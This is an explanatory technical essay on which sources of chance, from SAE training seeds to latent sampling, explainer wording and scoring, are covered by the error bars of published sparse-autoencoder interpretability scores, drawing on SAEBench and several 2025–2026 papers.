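# Which sources of variance interpretability claims quantify

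## How an interpretability score is made and where chance enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. It studies activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token of text (a word or a piece of one) and passes from layer to layer. A single position in such a list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain. Since 2023, many researchers have used a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then have a language model describe in plain English what each direction responds to, and test the description on other text.

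The test's score often comes with an error bar, which estimates how much the score would change if someone repeated the work. Repeating the work could mean rescoring the same directions on new text, picking other directions from the same set, or training the SAE again from scratch. An error bar can be about right for one of these and far too narrow for another.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.86 for a public SAE with about 32,000 latents, which reads layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its direction and its activation, and the dictionary is the full set of directions that one SAE training run produces. The score behind a claim such as "this dictionary's latents are interpretable, score 0.86" is the result of a long series of steps.

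### From activations to a dictionary

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h, in which most entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests, give the basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent on the current token, and the matching column of W_D is that latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to lower the loss

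ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The term ‖h‖₁ adds up the activations, so it penalises the SAE for using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form, with any suitable activation function in place of ReLU and any sparsity penalty in place of ‖h‖₁. The common variants differ mainly in these two choices. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the same idea across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

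Researchers hope that directions that reconstruct activations sparsely will also correspond to ideas a person can name. The loss does not measure this, so they use the explanation score to check it.

Chance enters before training begins, because the weights start as random numbers. These are determined by a seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Karvonen and colleagues start the decoder as the transpose (mirror image) of the encoder, so one random matrix sets both. They train on 500 million tokens and sample each batch at random from a rolling buffer of 250,000 activations. Every SAE gets the same data in the same order, which is sensible for comparing architectures but leaves out variation from data order. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, and the resulting dictionaries were not all the same.

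The training recipe is everything about the run except the seed: the model, the layer, the number of latents, the sparsity setting, and the training text.

### From a dictionary to a score

Scoring all 32,000 latents would take many language-model calls, so the SAEBench procedure samples 1,000 of them, about 3 percent. It excludes "dead" latents, which never activate on the text used. The average therefore describes only the latents that do activate, and which ones those are depends on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran an SAE with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and found that 15 percent of its latents never activated. On text that more closely matched the SAE's training data, 1 percent never activated.

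The next step is to choose the text examples. SAEBench runs 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model in passages of 128 tokens. For each latent, it picks the passages with the highest activations and samples some others with probability proportional to activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) normally shows the ten passages with the highest activations, but to study chance it takes ten at random from the top hundred. Each such random selection is a draw. Paulo and colleagues show 40 passages of 32 tokens each.

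The rule for choosing examples affects what the description covers. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' data responds to the word "buffer". Given only its strongest examples, the language model described the latent as responding to things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activation, it also included "buff" and "Buffy", and this broader description predicted the latent's activity better (0.93 against 0.74 on the detection score, defined below). For a latent about food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better, scoring 0.89, while the mixed ones produced a worse description that scored 0.54. Neither rule is simply correct, so a second team could reasonably choose differently.

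A language model, the explainer, then reads the examples and writes a description of a sentence or two. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 of those neurons and noted that more capable explainers earned higher average scores. The score therefore depends partly on which model writes the description, on the prompt, and on the wording the explainer happens to produce in that run.

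Finally, a scorer, also a language model, receives the description and a set of test passages. In the SAEBench procedure, each latent's set contains 14 shuffled passages: ten chosen at random, two with the highest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. The scorer predicts which passages activate the latent, and the latent's score is the share of correct predictions.

The average score of 0.86 corresponds to about 12 correct answers out of 14 (0.857). A scorer that answered "no" every time would score 0.71 without reading the description, because it would get the ten random passages right as long as the latent doesn't activate on them. Chanin measured a similar score, 0.69, on a reduced version of the test, using an SAE with random weights tuned to a normal level of sparsity. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from around 0.7 to 1, and a difference of 0.01 is about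 3% of that range.

### Four ways to score a description

SAEBench's score is a form of detection, one of four scores in common use.

**Simulation** is the original scoring method. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation). Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run simulation on a small mix of top and random passages. Implementations vary. For example, Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but their printed prompt calls for one number per passage.

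In **detection**, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, the scorer judges only whether a whole passage activates the latent. Some papers report accuracy, and others report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

**Fuzzing** comes from the same paper and tests the description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked, some correctly and some not, and judges whether the marks fit the description. The score is again an accuracy or an AUC.

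**Purity** runs in the other direction, from activations to concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model rate passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the described concept, and discard the doubtful 1s. They rank what remains by the latent's activation and compute the average precision:

AP = Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

Here j is a position in the ranking, p_j is the share of the top j passages that express the concept, and r_j is the share of all concept passages that appear in the top j. AP is 1 when every concept passage activates the latent more strongly than any other passage does, and it falls when unrelated passages rank near the top.

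These scores can differ sharply for the same description, so an interpretability score is close to meaningless unless the scoring method is named. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that mostly responds to the word "is". Its description, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer easily recognised a marked "is" but could not tell from the description which whole passages would activate the latent. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

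The table sorts the steps by whether they depend on chance or on a researcher's choice. A chance event comes out differently when the same team reruns its code, while a researcher's choice usually changes only when a different team does the work.

| Step | What chance decides | What the researcher decides |
|---|---|---|
| Train the SAE | Starting weights, and often the order of the data | Model, layer, size, sparsity, training text |
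| Pick latents | Which 1,000 | What counts as a live latent |
| Pick examples | Which passages turn up | Corpus, passage length, number of examples, top-only or mixed rule |
| Explain | The wording on that occasion | Explainer and prompt |
| Score | Test passages, variation in the scorer's answers | Scorer, prompt, type of score |

### Three claims behind one number

A reader can take "the latents are interpretable, score 0.86" in at least three ways, and each calls for its own error bar.

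The claim may be about this particular dictionary. Someone who plans to use the Llama SAE wants the average score over all its live latents. The dictionary won't be retrained, so the remaining uncertainty comes from whether the 1,000 sampled latents resemble the other 31,000 and from noise in the scoring. A team with enough money could eliminate the sampling uncertainty by scoring every live latent.

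An interpretability claim may be about the training recipe. For example, a paper may propose a new kind of SAE as a way to get more interpretable latents. Readers who plan to train their own SAEs want the average score over all the dictionaries the recipe could produce. Scoring every latent in one dictionary doesn't show how typical that dictionary is, however small the resulting error bar.

The claim may instead be about one named latent, for example that the "buffer" latent has a good description. The other 999 latents are almost no help in assessing this claim, which depends on how much this one latent's score changes with new passages, a new description or another explainer. As a rough calculation, if the scorer had an independent 86 percent chance of judging each of the 14 test passages correctly, the latent's score would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 14), or about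 0.09, from the test alone. That is over twenty times the error bar that a sample of 1,000 latents typically puts on the average. If the claim is that the latent reflects something in the language model, and not an accident of one training run, it also depends on whether a matching latent appears when somebody retrains the SAE, which no explanation score measures.

### Standard errors and what they hold fixed

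The standard deviation describes how far individual values spread around their average, while the standard error describes how far the average itself would vary across repeated samples. For L latents with independent scores and standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√L, so using four times as many latents halves it. Chanin applies the same rule to reruns, where averaging S of them divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by S. When the average is roughly normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side should contain the true value in about 95 percent of repeats.

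Every such interval is conditional on whatever is held fixed across the hypothetical repeats. In one version of the test in Chanin's audit, each rerun picks 1,000 new latents; in the other, all five reruns use the same 1,000. The spread between reruns in the fixed version includes noise from explaining and scoring the latents, but not variation from sampling them. Neither version retrains the SAE, so both describe uncertainty only for that particular SAE.

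The analyst decides which factors to treat as fixed, and that decision can change within one paper. When van der Ben and colleagues measure the reliability of scores, they treat draws as a sample from a larger population, but their four corpora and two explainers as a fixed set. When they split up the total variance, they model corpora and explainers as random too. Both choices are defensible, but an interval that treats the explainers as fixed applies only to those two explainers, so a reader who plans to use a third can't rely on it.

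A small model shows how the sources add up. Van der Ben and colleagues write each score as a grand mean plus independent contributions from the latent, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the architecture. For a claim about a training recipe, with the explainer and corpus held fixed, a similar sum will do:

score = μ + a_d + b_dl + e_dlr

Here μ is the recipe's long-run average. The term a_d is how far dictionary d as a whole sits above or below it, b_dl is how far latent l differs from the rest of its dictionary, and e_dlr is whatever changes when somebody explains and scores the same latent again. Call the standard deviations of these contributions s_D, s_L and s_R. Suppose a team trains D dictionaries, samples L latents from each and scores each latent R times. The average of all the scores then has variance

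s_D²/D + s_L²/(DL) + s_R²/(DLR)

and its square root is the standard error. The denominators count independent pieces of luck. There are DLR separate scorings and DL separate latents, but only D separate dictionaries. More repeats per latent shrink only the last term. More latents per dictionary shrink the last two and leave s_D²/D exactly where it was.

All latents in a dictionary share the same a_d, so averaging over a thousand of them leaves it unchanged. The same is true of a single explainer. If its vague style lowers every latent's score by 0.02, the average is 0.02 too low whether it covers 1,000 latents or 30,000. To generalise across explainers, a team has to add s_E²/E to the variance of the average, where s_E is the spread between explainers and E is the number used. With one explainer, this term is the full s_E². This holds only for the part of the effect that latents share. If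 an explainer describes latents for computer code well and latents for poetry badly, those differences partly cancel over a broad sample, much as ordinary noise does. The same reasoning applies to the scorer, the prompt and the corpus.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic. A team trains one dictionary, scores 1,000 latents once each and gets an average of 0.86. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.13. Since each latent has a single score, that figure already mixes real differences between latents with the noise of scoring, and so it stands in for s_L and s_R together. The usual standard error is

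0.13/√1000 ≈ 0.004

which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.852 to 0.868. For a claim about this dictionary, with this explainer and this corpus, that is a fair interval.

Now suppose that dictionaries from the same recipe differ in their true averages with a standard deviation of 0.01. That is a small spread, a thirteenth of the spread between latents. For a claim about the recipe, the standard error becomes

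√(0.01² + 0.13²/1000) ≈ 0.011

and the interval runs from about 0.839 to 0.881. The full standard error is 2.6 times the usual one, and some 86 percent of the variance comes from a source that the usual one leaves out. Scoring 30,000 latents would cut the usual figure to below 0.001 and leave the full one at 0.010. Spreading the original 1,000 scores over five dictionaries, 200 latents in each, would bring the full one down to 0.006 with no extra scoring, though the team would have to pay for four more training runs.

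The team also cannot work out the 0.01 from its data. All 1,000 scores contain the same a_d, so the spread among them does not depend on a_d. The team would have to train more than one dictionary to learn how much dictionaries differ.

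## What published error bars cover

In each of the five papers compared below, the interpretability scores come from one dictionary per configuration (a combination of language model, layer, architecture, size and sparsity). Measuring how much dictionaries differ between training runs would take at least two runs per configuration. Three of the papers are influential works from 2025, and two are critical studies from 2026. They were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common using a single dictionary is across the field.

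### From neurons to latents

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons had no uncertainty from dictionary training, because neurons are part of the language model itself. It also had none from sampling neurons, because OpenAI released explanations for all of them. Each neuron's score was still uncertain, since simulation used only a small mix of top and random passages. Paulo and colleagues describe the extra weight on top passages as a way to reduce variance with little compute, though it adds some bias. The scores vary less from one test to the next, so their error bars shrink, but the error bars don't account for the bias toward strong activations over typical ones.

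Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, applied SAEs to small language models. It showed the explainer examples from different levels of activation, a practice that Paulo and colleagues later adopted. The move from neurons to latents also made scores depend on a second training run, the SAE's, which has its own random starting weights. Earlier averages over neurons did not have to account for this source of variance.

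### Five papers side by side

Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline for explaining and scoring latents in bulk, and Karvonen and colleagues used a similar one in SAEBench to compare seven SAE architectures. One of the seven, the Matryoshka SAE, comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). It arranges its latents in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own. This pushes the early latents towards general ideas and leaves specific ones to the later latents.

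Of the two critical studies, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose weights stay partly random. The other, by van der Ben and colleagues, examines how choices in the scoring pipeline affect scores.

| Paper | Dictionaries per configuration | Latents scored | Explanations per latent | Examples shown to the explainer | What the reported range covers |
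|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 1 | Over 500 | 1 per setting tested | 40, from across the activation range | The middle half of the latents |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | The strongest, plus others weighted by activation | No range in the text |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | A range of activating examples | No range in the text |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 1 (3 seeds for other measures) | 200 | 1 | Up to 15 of the strongest | Nothing for interpretability; 3 seeds for other measures |
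| van der Ben and colleagues | 1 | About 250 per experiment | 1 per condition, over several corpora, draws and explainers | Normally the 10 strongest | Reliability across conditions, with 95 percent intervals |

Van der Ben and colleagues are the most explicit about what they left out. They vary the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and they name the scorer and the layer as sources of instability they did not study. They also propose a reporting checklist, under which authors should acknowledge using a single draw as a limitation. They do not list retraining among their omissions, though it affects one of their results. They compare three architectures using one SAE of each, so the variance they attribute to architecture also includes variation between training runs.

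### A range over latents

Paulo and colleagues report an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the latents' scores, beside every score in their comparison tables. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, the median detection score is 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.85. For SAEs with 16,000 latents, the median is 0.70, with a range of 0.59 to 0.79.

An interquartile range describes how much scores vary between latents. Scoring more latents makes it more accurate but no narrower, whereas a standard error shrinks. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so someone who mistook them for error bars would conclude that the two sizes are indistinguishable.

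A rough calculation points the other way. In a normal distribution the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, which puts the standard deviations here near 0.16 and 0.15. The standard error of a median is about 1.25 s/√L. With 500 latents on each side, that gives 0.009 and 0.008, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.009² + 0.008²) ≈ 0.012

The observed gap of 0.04 is more than three times as large, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for the difference between these particular dictionaries.

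Paulo and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that SAEs with more latents have higher scores. An interval over latents cannot settle whether size has this effect when each size has one dictionary per layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose with size in all of their architectures, which is a loose form of replication. But van der Ben and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite the FADE paper by Puri and colleagues as finding lower scores for larger dictionaries. Intervals over latents would not have revealed this disagreement, which may well be due to the FADE team scoring descriptions differently.

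Error bars can also be mislabeled. In the same paper, simulation scores rest on only 100 latents and have ranges such as 0.28 to 0.32, which the captions also describe as interquartile. These ranges are surprisingly narrow, since the matching range for detection is about five times as wide and the individual latents that Paulo and colleagues discuss have simulation scores from 0.04 to 0.73 (though they chose those latents because their scores disagreed). If simulation scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of an average over 100 latents would be 0.02, which is half the width of the printed range. The simulation column may therefore report a different quantity from the columns next to it.

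### Sparsity sweeps in place of repeats

Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture at six target levels of sparsity, from 20 to 640 active latents per token, but as far as their text describes, they did not train any configuration twice. They recommend that others also train at several sparsity levels, partly to make sure that an improvement is not statistical noise.

This argument has some merit. If two recipes were equally good and chance affected each level independently, one of them would lead at all six levels with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. With the five levels that Bussmann and colleagues used for their Matryoshka SAEs, the figure is about 6 percent. An architecture that leads along the whole curve has therefore passed a meaningful test that it would have failed if its curve kept crossing its rival's.

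The calculation assumes that chance affects each run independently, which these studies do not guarantee. Bussmann and colleagues followed SAEBench in giving every SAE the same data in the same order. Korznikov and colleagues also gave all their SAEs the same starting weights. Sharing data and starting weights makes a comparison fairer, because chance effects that help both recipes equally cancel out of the difference. But a particular set of starting weights might suit one recipe better than another. If every run in the sweep uses those weights, the advantage can show up at every level, and detecting it would require runs with new seeds.

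This matters less when the gap between methods is large. The main argument for Matryoshka SAEs is that they reduce absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for female names might respond to all of them except "Lily". At 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for their SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Chance differences between dictionaries trained with the same recipe would have to be enormous to produce that gap.

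A much smaller gap can also be too large to attribute to differences between seeds. Matryoshka SAEs explained 70 percent of the variance in activations, against 72 percent for BatchTopK. When Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with three seeds on the same layer of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, the variance explained had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They used a different sparsity level and training text, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but the 2-point gap is twenty times as large.

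Other measures vary far more across seeds than reconstruction does, so steady reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary's other properties are steady. For the same SAEs, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.026 for sparse probing, which tests how well single latents identify labelled concepts, and 0.049 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without altering related facts. On either measure, a difference of 0.02 between single runs could easily come from the choice of seed.

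Interpretability scores fall somewhere on this scale, but none of the five papers shows where. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka latents are about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents and more interpretable than those of many other architectures. In the invented example of the previous section, scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 between latents and 0.01 between dictionaries. With those numbers, one dictionary per recipe and 1,000 latents in each, the difference between two recipes would have a standard error of

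√(2 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.13²/1000) ≈ 0.015

and a gap smaller than 0.03 could easily be luck. A count of latents alone would suggest a standard error of 0.006.

Even if two training runs had equal averages, they could learn different features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which proposes a way to make Matryoshka latents more consistent, notes that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features from one run to the next.

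### Reproducible scores can still be uncertain

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) requires every metric to be "deterministic and reproducible". This is a sensible rule for software, because if two teams run the same evaluation on the same SAE and get different numbers, they should be able to rule out chance and look for a bug.

Researchers often make a random procedure deterministic by fixing its seed, so that a rerun picks the same latents and passages and returns the same score. This makes the score look precise, but another seed would have been just as legitimate and would have given a different score. Fixing the seed hides this variation without reducing it. Chanin's audit of SAEBench measures some of this variation.

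Karvonen and colleagues describe some of their metrics as relatively noisy and give differing noise levels as one reason not to combine the metrics into a single score. They also note that researchers had struggled in earlier work to find statistically significant differences between architectures using automated interpretability. But the text gives no estimate of the noise in the interpretability scores, so readers can't tell whether a particular gap between scores exceeds it.

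### A conference rule and one answer to it

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist about their paper, and Korznikov and colleagues reproduce it at the end of theirs. Its guidelines on statistical significance include the rule that "The factors of variability that the error bars are capturing should be clearly stated". The listed examples are the train/test split, initialisation, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run under given conditions. Authors should also explain how they calculated the error bars and say whether these show standard deviations or standard errors. They can answer "yes" to the item if they report error bars, intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims.

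Korznikov and colleagues answered "yes", citing means and standard deviations "across runs for all metrics" in their appendix. The appendix tables cover variance explained, two versions of sparse probing, and causal editing, but not interpretability. A figure caption near the start of the paper is more accurate, stating that the interpretability score comes from a single run. That score is one of the main comparisons in the abstract, so the omission affects a main claim.

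The single-run result is an average score of 0.90 for a trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for a version whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, each over 200 latents. The paper gives no standard deviation for these scores, but if it were 0.10, each average would have a standard error of about 0.007, and the difference would have one of 0.010. The gap would then be two standard errors, without accounting for variation between training runs. Leaving out that variation does little harm to the paper's argument that the two scores are close, but it would be a serious weakness in a paper that used the same gap to show that one method was better.

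The main text calls the error figures in the appendix standard errors, but the appendix labels them standard deviations. With three seeds, the two differ by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the appendix is right, the sparse probing score of 0.721 ± 0.026 has a standard error of 0.015. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a 95 percent interval needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. That interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.79, much wider than the printed ± 0.026.

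Korznikov and colleagues still did more than the 2025 papers in this set. They repeated training for three of their four kinds of measure, on three combinations of model and layer, and used the repeated runs to test significance. They state that their main sparsity sweeps use a single seed. The papers by Paulo and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues appeared at a different conference, ICML, and contain no checklist of this kind.

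The rule requires a paper to say what its error bar measures, but not to choose an error bar that fits its claim. A paper could claim a better training recipe, report a correctly labeled standard error over 1,000 latents from one dictionary, and still comply. The label would at least let a careful reader spot the mismatch.

### The case for a single run

Researchers have good reasons to train each configuration once. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train one SAE on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They compared two architectures, each with a trained version and three partly random ones, at five sparsity levels. For a single layer of one model, that takes 40 training runs, or 20 days on one processor. Three seeds per configuration would take 60 days. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, so three seeds each would have required more than 400 extra runs.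 With a fixed amount of compute, those runs would have replaced runs on other architectures, sizes or sparsity levels, and a benchmark with a third of the coverage would be less useful to most people.

Repeats are also unnecessary for a claim about one released dictionary, where an interval over latents is correct. For example, Paulo and colleagues released descriptions of the latents in several public SAEs, and anyone who looks up one of those latents is using that exact dictionary.

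Limited resources are a much weaker excuse for scoring an SAE only once than for training only one. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretability test took about nine minutes on a consumer graphics card for an SAE with 16,000 latents. Training took dozens of times longer, though the hardware and SAE sizes differ too much for an exact ratio. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection scoring with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 latents, or about $6 per 1,000. A team with the budget to train an SAE can also score its latents several times with new passages.

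Repeating the training can also take less time than a full set of reruns. Korznikov and colleagues ran their three seeds at only one of the five sparsity levels. For the 40-run sweep above, two extra seeds at one level add 16 runs, which take eight days instead of the 40 days needed to repeat every level. The resulting spread is a direct measurement only for that level, and applying it to the others is an educated guess.

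Teams could also estimate the spread from shorter runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs during training and found that many metrics reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million tokens, so ten runs of that length would use as many tokens as one full run. They warn that small numerical gains late in training may still bring major qualitative improvements. Dictionaries might also become more or less alike as training continues, so a team would need at least a few full-length runs to check that the short ones give a similar spread.

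## How much scores change when different latents are sampled

In a May 2026 audit, SAEBench co-author Chanin measured how noisy the benchmark's scores are by running each metric five times, with different seeds, on finished public SAEs. Chanin turned off caching so that no run could reuse activations from an earlier one. Each SAE's weights were the same in all five runs, so any spread in its scores is measurement noise.

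The audit covers four SAEs. Two are from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One has about 65,000 latents and the other has 16,000. The third was trained on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and the fourth is the Llama SAE that scored 0.86. The last two each have about 32,000 latents.

### What a new seed changes

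For the explanation score, a new seed can change the explainer's and scorer's answers as well as which 1,000 latents are sampled, so Chanin also ran the fixed-latent version described earlier.

The other metrics search the whole dictionary for the latents that best match concepts people have labelled, such as a person's profession, instead of sampling latents at random. A new seed can change which texts they use and how their probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from activations, are trained.

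A sparse probe uses only k latents. Karvonen and colleagues built a version with 35 yes-or-no tasks, each using 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) begins with a probe trained on biased data, for example where every professor is male and every nurse is female. It sets the N latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures how much better the probe then identifies professions on balanced data:

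SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

Here A is accuracy, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents most important to one class and tests whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. RAVEL is the causal-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also ran.

The table gives the mean, standard deviation (SD) and coefficient of variation (CV, the SD divided by the mean) over five runs. RAVEL has no Llama figures because SAEBench's version works only with Gemma.

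| Metric | Llama SAE: mean | SD | CV | Gemma 65k SAE: mean | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score, new latents each run | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Explanation score, same latents | 0.858 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.846 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.742 | 0.003 | 0.4% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.782 | 0.003 | 0.4% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
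| RAVEL, overall | – | – | – | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL, intended change only | – | – | – | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| SCR, 2 latents | 0.045 | 0.005 | 11% | 0.048 | 0.003 | 6.4% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.121 | 0.006 | 4.6% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.017 | 0.003 | 18% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.127 | 0.004 | 2.9% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

The CV understates the noise in the explanation score because the useful part of the score's scale starts at around 0.7. On the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE, the score's SD is 0.003, which is 0.4 percent of its mean but about 3 percent of the 0.096 gap between the real SAE and the random-weight one. SCR with ten latents is about zero for the random SAE, so its CV needs no such correction, and on the same Gemma SAE it is also 3 percent. The two metrics are therefore about equally noisy relative to the gap between the real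 and random SAEs.

RAVEL's overall score also hides some variation because it averages two parts, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other facts alone. On the larger Gemma SAE, these parts had SDs of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had an SD of only 0.001. That can happen only if the two parts moved in almost exactly opposite directions from run to run, so the balance between them varied even though the overall score was reproducible.

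### From 1,000 latents to 100

If sampling latents causes most of the noise in the explanation score, the rule s/√L gives the spread between individual latents:

s ≈ 0.004 × √1000 ≈ 0.13

With 100 latents, the standard error would then be 0.13/√100, or about 0.013.

The runs with fixed latents show that sampling does not dominate. On the Llama SAE, scoring the same latents again gave an SD of 0.003, nearly as large as the full 0.004. Subtracting the variances leaves

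√(0.004² − 0.003²) ≈ 0.0026

for the choice of latents, which implies a spread of about 0.08 between their underlying scores. The chance error of a 14-passage test, about 0.09 by the earlier calculation, gives a similar answer: removing it from 0.13 also leaves about 0.08. The close match is partly luck, since the published SDs have only one significant digit.

The estimate of 0.013 for 100 latents doesn't depend on this split. Both kinds of noise average out across latents if the scoring errors are independent, so the total falls as 1/√L. Chanin's smaller test, with 200 latents and three runs per SAE, provides a rough check. It included the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE and a copy with shuffled decoder directions. The explanation score doesn't use the decoder, so the two should be equally noisy. Their SDs were 0.010 and 0.005, which pool to about 0.008, compared with the 0.007 predicted from the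 1,000-latent result.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. Chanin puts the true SD between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, so an estimate of 0.004 is consistent with a true SD from 0.002 to 0.012. The four SAEs had similar estimated SDs, between 0.003 and 0.004. If their true SDs are the same, pooling all 20 runs narrows the range to about 0.003 to 0.005.

The next table uses the spread of 0.13 to show what score differences are detectable at different sample sizes. The last column is the gap that two equally good SAEs would exceed in only 5 percent of comparisons.

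| Latents scored per SAE | Standard error of one average | Gap needed between two SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Chanin's own threshold for 1,000 latents is stricter, at 3.93 SDs or about 0.016, because it allows for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from five runs. For averages of three or five runs per SAE, the audit lists thresholds of about 1.6 and 1.0 SDs, but its formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5. Anyone using the printed values would therefore accept too many differences as real.

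The spread of 0.13 also applies only to SAEBench's version of the score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests whether a judge can use other examples, without a written description, to recognise a latent's activating passages. A third of latents scored above 80 percent and one in seven below 30 percent. A normal curve through those two points has an SD of about 0.33, so an average over 100 latents would have a standard error of about 0.033.

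### Gaps between SAEs

Several papers compare SAEs using samples of 100 or 200 latents. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.02 between trained and partly random SAEs, which is two standard errors under the standard deviation assumed earlier. Using Chanin's spread instead raises the standard error to 0.013, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, though Korznikov and colleagues' scoring pipeline differs from SAEBench's.

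Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and tested whether the more interpretable ones are also better for steering, which means changing a model's output by amplifying a latent. They scored 1,000 latents in each SAE but averaged only a random 100 of them, the same 100 they used for steering. Averaging all 1,000 would have cut the standard error of each SAE's average from 0.013 to 0.004 without any more scoring. If two SAEs' true average scores differed by 0.02, averages over 100 latents would rank them in the wrong order about 13 percent of the time, compared with about once in 5,000 comparisons for averages over 1,000.

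Noise from sampling latents pulls correlations towards zero. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering and concluded that the link is fairly weak. If the SAEs' true average interpretability scores had an SD of 0.02, correcting for this noise under a normal model would raise the correlation only to about 0.36. The correction ignores noise in the steering scores and the effect of using the same latents for both measures, but the conclusion probably still holds.

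The same noise can hide small differences within an SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies latents that stop activating when a prompt's noun gains an adjective. It follows the SAEBench procedure and compares up to 100 of these "lost" latents with latents that stay active and with a random control group. The group averages often fall within each other's error bars, although the lost latents tend to score lowest. With 100 latents per group, a single comparison would usually miss a true difference of 0.02. A consistent tendency across many layers and models is better evidence, provided the comparisons don't share the same chance errors.

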